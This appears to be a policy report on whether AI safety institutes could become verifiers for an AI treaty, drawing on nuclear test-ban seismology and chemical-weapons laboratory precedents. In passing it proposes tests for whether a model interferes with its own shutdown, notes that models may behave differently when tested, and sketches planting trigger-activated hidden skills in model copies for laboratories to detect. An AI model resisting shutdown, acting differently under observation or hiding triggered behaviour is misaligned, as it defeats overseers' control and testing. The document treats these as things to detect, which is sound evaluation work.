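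The first joint test could be on loss of control. The Asia Society expects a bilateral process to start with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, and to reach loss of control only in the most optimistic case. But loss of control might be easier to test jointly, because Xi and Bessent have both called for human control and the tasks needn't contain weapons secrets. For example, testers could give a model a long job on a simulated computer, tell it that an operator will switch it off before it finishes, and record whether it interferes. The results would also be useful to the Network's members, because the Network has never run a joint exercise on loss of control.

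This kind of test would give the two countries practice in settling disagreements about scores before a score could lead to an accusation. It would reveal nothing about the closed models that a treaty would most need to cover.

China could take part in shared testing without joining the Network. Companies that already worry about their results reaching nine other governments would worry even more if China were one of them. A separate exercise on open models would avoid that problem. Singapore would be a sensible host, since it led much of the Network's testing and has included Mandarin in its work. The United States did not take part in the 2025 exercise on agents, so the other members could also run a test with Chinese laboratories first and invite the United States later.

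### Britain, Canada and Germany

Other governments are extending their testing without waiting for Washington and Beijing. The table shows what each effort adds.

| Effort | Checking capacity | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| UK–Canada partnership, October 2026 | Regular exchanges on methods; perhaps coordinated evaluations and shared staff | No |
| Germany's institute, decided in June 2026 | A new group of testers, once it opens | Not on companies, unless lawmakers give it powers |
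| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | None of its own; political support for comparable tests | No |
| Britain's G20 presidency, 2027 | None yet; a forum that includes the United States and China | G20 declarations are not legally binding |

Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October, two days after news that UK AISI had regained access to American models. They first agreed to work together on AI safety science in May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out firm plans for regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, new risks and ways to test them. The two governments are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

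Those two ideas are the most useful for verification. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running a model in any of the Network's joint exercises. If Canadian staff spent six months at UK AISI and then repeated one of its tests in Canada, the two countries could check each other's results instead of both relying on one institute's score. But most of the strongest closed models would still come from American companies, and the partnership gives neither government a right to test them.

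The partners will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This helps because members of the Network may not want to show all ten governments how well a model can hack. But China is unlikely to accept evidence from an intelligence alliance of its rivals.

The two governments also plan to make their security standards compatible, so that each can recognise practices that follow the other's standards. This is modest work, but a treaty body that relied on tests from more than one country would need something similar.

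Germany has belonged to the Network only through the EU. In June 2026 its National Security Council decided to create an AI Security Institute of its own, DE-AISI, which will study the abilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. The plans attracted wider public attention during a debate over whether criminals could use Claude Mythos to attack German banks. In September, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reported that Berlin, Munich, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were still competing to host it.

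Its mandate was equally unsettled. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to study the threats frontier models pose to national security and to stay out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in workplaces and public services as well. Bitkom's focus would be more useful for a treaty on superintelligence, because a new institute with a broad remit could easily spend its first few years on other subjects.

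Wählisch points out, however, that a pure research body of the kind Bitkom prefers may hesitate to criticise companies if it depends on them for access. A company can also mention in its own report that a government tested its model, without revealing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was adequate. He wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand changes when the institute finds a serious threat, and when the EU's AI Office must become involved.

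The AI Office could appoint German testers as its independent experts under the AI Act, which would let them examine a model even if its developer had refused to cooperate. Britain does not have this option. The German government has not said it plans this. It would have to protect the institute's freedom to publish, because the AI Office would gain little from experts whose ministry could suppress their findings.

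### Wider agreements and the G20

The Paris Declaration of 9 November, also known as the Paris Call, has more signatories but requires less of them. It calls for work on verification but creates no body to do it. Neither the United States nor China signed. A company that signed can expect criticism if it refuses outside testing, but the declaration gives no government the right to enter its premises or demand a model.

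Canada has backed other efforts this autumn. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September, and three days later Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. Middle powers, meaning influential countries without an AI company that rivals the leading American or Chinese ones, are clearly willing to work together. They can share the cost of expensive tests, study open models without needing permission, and refuse to buy systems from developers that won't submit to testing. But they can't inspect the strongest closed models before release without American or Chinese help.

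In October and December 2026, the London think tank Chatham House proposed that Britain take a leading role among middle powers and through the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to make AI central to it. UK AISI gives Britain technical expertise that few other middle powers can match. But Britain is less able to speak for them while an American request can interrupt UK AISI's work.

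One clear advantage of the G20 over the Network is that China is already a member. Eight of the Network's ten members also belong to the G20 (Singapore does not, and Kenya takes part only through the African Union). But the G20 has no inspectors or laboratories, and it works by consensus, so Trump or Xi could block any demand for access to closed models.

As president, Britain could propose a smaller step, a joint test of open models that follows a published procedure and in which laboratories from any member could take part. Neither the United States nor China would have to admit foreign testers or reveal an unreleased model. If both agreed, their testers would have to compare transcripts directly, which they have not yet done in any of the Network's exercises. British officials will have an early chance to find out whether either would accept, because Trump and Xi are due to meet at the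 G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

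## Whether technical networks can become treaty verifiers

A joint test of open models would be a small beginning, but scientists from rival countries have started small before, and in one case their work became a worldwide monitoring system. From 1976, the Group of Scientific Experts spent 20 years working out how to exchange earthquake records before governments agreed to ban nuclear tests. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) instead has national laboratories analyse the samples its inspectors collect, and some of those laboratories are in countries that deeply distrust one another.

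### Twenty years of earthquake records

In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion to release no radioactive debris. Other countries could detect such a test only by its seismic waves, so the range at which instruments could pick them up mattered a great deal. The American Atomic Energy Commission announced that the limit was 400 kilometres, then changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by one of the Group's Italian members, calls the announcement a low point in the technical debate. Governments could hardly base a treaty on one country's account of what instruments could detect.

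Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in July 1958. The British delegation proposed at least 160 monitoring posts on land, which were never built. They would have identified about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest. The Soviet Union estimated that there would be 20 of these doubtful events a year, and the United States estimated 100.

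More expert meetings followed over the next 15 years. After one in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a standing group with a clear mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created one and asked it to specify the stations of an international monitoring system, the links between them, and the data centres that would analyse the signals.

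Soviet experts missed the first session but had joined by the fourth, a year later. The Group then ran three large trials:

- In 1984, stations sent in short measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. Most of these travelled over the telecommunications network that weather services used.
- In 1991, they also exchanged full recordings of the waves. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data.
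- From January 1995 to February 2000, more than 50 countries supported a single prototype data centre in Arlington. Its bulletins listed 99,212 events.

Most of the signals came from natural earthquakes, so the scientists could practise daily without anyone setting off a bomb.

The Group had no power to negotiate. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a brief by VERTIC, a London organisation that studies treaty verification, says governments had little or no appetite for a test ban when they set the Group up. The Group's research continued regardless of the state of political talks, but its formal link to the disarmament conference gave governments a reason to send experts and pay for stations. According to a report to the Conference on Disarmament, the experts who contributed included Americans, Soviets, Chinese, Indians, Pakistanis and Iranians.

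### What the test ban treaty added

Negotiations began in 1994, and the United Nations adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all worked at the Norwegian seismic research institute NORSAR, reports that the negotiators drew heavily on the Group's results. The treaty banned all nuclear explosions and called for a permanent organisation with a secretariat. It also added on-site inspections and sensors for radioactive particles, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air.

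Seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four technologies, and Ringdal (1996) gave the Group most of the credit. As its scientific secretary he had an interest in saying so, but the trials had given negotiators a starting point. When a data centre in Vienna replaced the prototype on 20 February 2000, as North and Stead record, it took over software that had been running for five years. Many of the Group's members went on to work for the new organisation.

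The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect, because 44 named countries must all ratify it and some have not. A preparatory commission runs the monitoring system in the meantime. By November 2021 it had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities, and the system had detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The commission can record a suspicious explosion, but it can't send inspectors to the site until the treaty is in force.

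The treaty also leaves it to governments, rather than the secretariat, to decide whether someone has broken the ban. Each government needs people who can interpret the data, and NORSAR does this for Norway. An AI safety institute could do the same job under an AI treaty, advising its government on whether another country's test results were convincing.

### A seismometer needs no permission

AI safety institutes lack the independent access that seismic networks have. In 1968 Norway and the United States agreed to build a large array of seismic sensors in south-eastern Norway, partly because the local rock was good for recording Soviet explosions. The sensors did not need Moscow's permission to record them. UK AISI's testers can see only the models that developers hand over or publish, and a secret model gives off no signal that they could record from London. For AI, the nearest equivalents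 to a seismometer are satellite images and intelligence, which the institutes do not control.

The institutes are also measuring something that changes much faster. The seismic waves from a five-kiloton explosion were much the same in 1996 as in 1976, so the Group's knowledge accumulated. A hacking test from 2024 may already be so easy for new models that it can't distinguish between them. Some of the institutes' knowledge lasts longer, such as how to record settings and calculate margins of error, but they must keep replacing the tests.

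Open models are the AI equivalent of earthquakes, since they appear regularly and rival laboratories can practise on them.

The Group's work on seismology did not need the full twenty years, which would be far too long to prepare for an AI treaty. For much of that time, governments did not want a ban. When they did, the negotiations took about two years, partly because so much of the technical work already existed. AI institutes could gain the same advantage by preparing a system before anyone asks for it, as long as they know roughly what the treaty will need.

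### Laboratories that rivals accept

Work on detecting chemical weapons also began long before the treaty. A Finnish research project started in 1973 and became a permanent institute in 1994, according to doc.surf's *Finnish Institute for Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In 1990 Finland's foreign ministry published an international comparison of laboratories, designed to test the existing procedures.

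Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. In the meantime, a preparatory commission drafted rules for inspections and equipment. OPCW documents show that the commission's staff aimed to test laboratories every three months during 1995. In May 1997 the treaty's members adopted the commission's grading rules in the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997). The chemists thus did much of their preparation after governments had committed themselves to the treaty but before it took effect. The seismologists had worked for most of their 20 years without any such commitment.

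The Chemical Weapons Convention gave inspectors legal rights that no laboratory could have given itself. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors have unimpeded access to the site, choose what to inspect, have diplomatic immunity, and may send coded messages to headquarters. A government can reject an inspector in advance, but it can't remove anyone from the team once it has notice of an inspection.

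A sample then goes through several steps:

1. The host's staff take it while the inspectors watch. The host may keep a portion or a duplicate.
2. Where possible, the inspectors analyse it on the spot with their own approved equipment.
3. If it has to leave the site, the head of the OPCW is responsible for its security and selects at least two laboratories.
4. The laboratories receive it under a code, so they don't know where it came from. They report only what is relevant to the analysis the OPCW requested.
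5. The OPCW puts the results in its inspection report, with details of the equipment and methods.

The OPCW chooses only from laboratories that it has designated. To be designated, a laboratory must have a recognised quality system and score either three As or two As and a B in three consecutive proficiency tests. It must normally take a test every year. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, including laboratories in the United States, China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan.

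The OPCW had suspended four of the 29 laboratories. Judging by their grades, the four were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The Chinese, Russian and Iranian laboratories got an A in every round they entered between 2023 and 2025, while Britain's Porton Down and America's Lawrence Livermore each got a B in 2023. These grades are good evidence that the OPCW doesn't favor laboratories because of their countries' alliances, and they give each government a reason to take a rival's laboratory seriously.

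The tests are hard. Livermore's samples contained tiny amounts of chemical warfare agents and related substances, mixed with other chemicals meant to confuse the analysis (Science & Technology Review, 2003). Livermore passed three such tests between November 2001 and October 2002. By 2003, six years after the treaty took effect, no designated laboratory had received a sample from a real inspection. The practice was still worthwhile, because it is better to discover disagreements between laboratories in a test than during an international crisis.

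### A model is not a soil sample

Chemists have an easier object to study than AI safety institutes do. A nerve agent produces a characteristic pattern in instrument readings, which designated laboratories can compare with an agreed database. But proving that a sample contains no banned chemical is much harder than confirming one the host has declared, because some entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention cover huge families of substances. Mesilaakso (2005), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chemicals Analysis*, gives an estimate of millions of possible chemicals for a single entry.

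AI testers have no database showing what a dangerous ability looks like. They have to elicit the ability, and the result depends on how skilfully they do so. Unlike a sample of sarin, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Custody is a bigger problem. A laboratory that receives a frontier model's weights has the whole product and could run it, alter it or pass it on, whereas one that receives a few grams of a chemical learns little that would help a competitor. No American company would willingly send its weights to Beijing, and Chinese companies would be just as reluctant to send theirs to Washington.

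### Keeping the Network narrow

Nobody has had to give these precedents much weight so far, because the Network's members have no plan to become a treaty body. Governments could leave it that way. The Group of Scientific Experts lasted through some of the worst years of the Cold War partly because it had no authority over anyone, and the Network has also benefited from having none. An American administration that dislikes foreign regulation has stayed in the Network and supplied the draft behind its first shared guidance, but it would probably have left if the Network could inspect American companies.

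A narrow Network is also useful without a treaty. CSIS compares shared definitions to a common measuring stick, which lets governments measure safety on the same scale even if they want different levels of it. If they later agreed on a limit, they would only have to choose a point on that scale.

However, a technical group can last for years without producing anything that a treaty uses. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification studies how to verify that a country has dismantled its nuclear warheads. The European Leadership Network's *IPNDV in the context of the upcoming NPT RevCon* explains that American and Russian arms agreements have counted missiles and other delivery systems but not covered the dismantling of warheads. The partnership's methods may be needed one day, but no current treaty calls for them.

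The same could happen to the Network. The Group of Scientific Experts had a specific goal from the start because governments had asked it to design a monitoring system. The Network's members have only undertaken to improve the measurement of AI in general. They might spend years refining tests while negotiators had no way to confirm which model was being tested.

Governments could deal with this by giving the Network a new task without new powers. They might ask a working group to specify what an AI verification system would need, whether or not anyone planned a treaty. VERTIC reports that Dahlman, who later chaired the Group of Scientific Experts, concluded from the Group's experience that scientists can do this preparatory work even when governments have made no commitment to negotiate. If the American government objected, the other members could start without it. But preparation would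 not give testers access to a laboratory that refused to admit them.

### Giving the Network powers

The quickest solution might be to write the Network into a treaty and give it a right of entry. The institutes already have staff, working methods and contacts at the main companies. The chemical weapons treaty took more than four years to go from signature to entry into force, even though its chemists had a long head start. AI companies could release several generations of models in that time. A Network with legal powers would also be less exposed to interference like the White House request that apparently held up British testing in September 2026.

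Each institute belongs to a government whose conduct it might have to judge, and neither the American nor the British institute is fully independent. Even if both behaved impeccably, China would be admitting inspectors from a network that the United States and its partners created without it. Companies might also withdraw from voluntary tests before the treaty took effect if they expected the results to be used against them.

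A well-written treaty could remedy much of this. It would replace the companies' goodwill with a legal duty to cooperate. China could join with the same rights as the United States, and the organisation could employ its own inspectors, with immunities like those of the OPCW's staff. But with different members, its own staff and a right of entry, the Network would be a new body under the old name. Governments might find it easier to design a new body from the beginning, and companies could keep cooperating with the existing Network while governments negotiated.

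### A new inspectorate with the institutes as laboratories

The OPCW's division of labour would suit the institutes better. A new international inspectorate would have the right of entry and control the evidence, while the institutes would provide the testing expertise. They could keep their names, their domestic work and their place in government. The American centre is instructed to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules, which would be a serious conflict of interest for an inspector. The conflict would matter less for a laboratory that had to report what a model did and show its transcripts to a second laboratory.

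Using two laboratories also reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability. If each has a 20% chance of overlooking it and their errors are independent, both will overlook it only 4% of the time. In practice, two teams that use the same software and guidance will tend to make the same mistakes. The inspectorate would therefore want common rules for recording and scoring, but it should let each team choose how to draw out the ability. Pairing an American team with a Chinese one would probably help, since they would have less in common and more reason to check each other's work.

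The OPCW can send a sample to two laboratories, but an AI inspectorate could not safely give two laboratories custody of a secret model, so the testers would have to travel instead. Chemical inspectors already prefer to analyse samples on site. Mesilaakso describes a "blinded" mode on their instrument that protects the host's secrets by showing only information relevant to the treaty's listed chemicals. The host can keep the hard disk afterwards.

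To verify an AI treaty, two teams might go to the developer's data centre with their own questions and run the model on a machine that both sides have examined. They would take away only the scores and margins of error, leaving the transcripts in the building. But testers often need transcripts to work out why their scores differ, so the teams would have to read them on site and settle any disagreement before they went home.

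No machine can yet protect both the model and the testers' questions from a hostile government. Even so, this plan has the best precedent of the three and would require the least from the institutes. Keeping the Network narrow is a sensible policy until there is a treaty, because a new inspectorate would need a group of laboratories that already cooperate.

### What conversion would take

Governments would have to make six changes, and they could begin all of them before signing a treaty. The times in the table are rough guesses based on these precedents and the state of the technology, and they assume that the governments concerned want the work done.

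| Change | What could come before a treaty | What needs a treaty | Time for the early part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | A few permanent staff to organise tests and keep records | Inspectors, and a council that can send them | Under 1 year |
| Accredited laboratories | Regular proficiency tests on open models | Authority to test models in disputes | 1–2 years |
| Custody rules for models | A draft procedure, and practice with open models | A duty to produce the model inspectors choose | About 1 year |
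| Rival states as members | Joint tests between laboratories | Equal rights and duties for governments | About 1 year |
| Legal access | National laws that let institutes test models at home | Entry for foreign inspectors | 1–3 years |
| Protection of secrets | Secure test machines, and attempts to break into them | Agreed penalties for leaks | 2–5 years |

A secretariat would be the easiest to start. Four senior United Nations officials served the Group of Scientific Experts as secretaries over its 20 years, so the cost need not be high. Adan and colleagues suggested that the Network's members pay for a secretariat jointly, which would make the Network less dependent on the British government, which now coordinates it.

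Under a treaty, the decision-making rules would matter more than the number of staff. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied several arms-control bodies for lessons about AI. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, 13 of the 35 board seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the rest. An AI council could similarly reserve seats for the United States and China. If it decided by majority, neither could block an inspection alone, although they might refuse to join on those terms.

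Of these changes, accreditation suits the institutes best. To run a test like the OPCW's, an organiser could take ten copies of an open model and secretly train three of them in a harmless but unusual skill, such as breaking an invented cipher. Those three might use the skill only when a prompt contained a certain phrase. Each laboratory would receive all ten copies under code numbers and report which ones had the skill. The grade would have to count false positives as well as missed copies, because a laboratory that flagged all ten would find the three altered copies but wrongly flag the other seven.

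With two rounds a year, a laboratory could pass three tests in 12 months, about as long as Livermore took. If the first round were in mid-2027, the first laboratories could qualify by mid-2028. Weaker laboratories would need help. The OPCW pairs such laboratories with experienced partners and lets them exchange staff, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. A similar scheme could help Kenya and Canada start running models themselves.

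Rules of custody would begin when inspectors chose a model at the data centre. They could calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the model's weights. The developer and the inspectors would both keep the code and recalculate it before every test. They would also record who had used the model, and erase any temporary copies in front of witnesses when testing ended. The institutes could rehearse this procedure with open models next year. A matching hash would show that nobody had changed the model since the inspectors chose it, but the inspectors would need other evidence that the company used that model.

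Protecting secrets would take longer, and governments have abandoned verification before for fear of exposing them. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a weapons programme that stayed hidden until defectors revealed it. The United States rejected one proposed way of checking compliance because it might expose companies' secrets. AI companies will raise the same objection as the biotechnology companies, with good reason. The institutes could respond by inviting AI companies to attack the test machines and publishing how many attacks succeeded.

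National governments can pass some of the laws on access by themselves. Britain could require developers there to let UK AISI test their models, much as the EU's AI Office can already demand access under the AI Act. Such laws would help with companies based or selling in the places that pass them. But a Chinese inspector would still need the American government's consent to enter a data centre in Texas, and only an agreement between the two governments could require the United States to give it.

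A treaty can't guarantee inspectors access either. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. The following January, the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty. The United States knew at once that it had lost its inspections, unlike an ally kept waiting for access to an AI model under today's voluntary arrangements.

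Rival states could start working together before they trusted each other enough to sign anything. Adan and colleagues proposed bringing in Chinese university centres, technical organisations or well-known individuals as associates or observers of the Network, without voting rights. That would be a reasonable first step, but laboratories that had to pass the same tests should soon have an equal say in designing them. The Soviet experts arrived late in Geneva, but by 1991 Moscow hosted one of the Group's experimental data centres.
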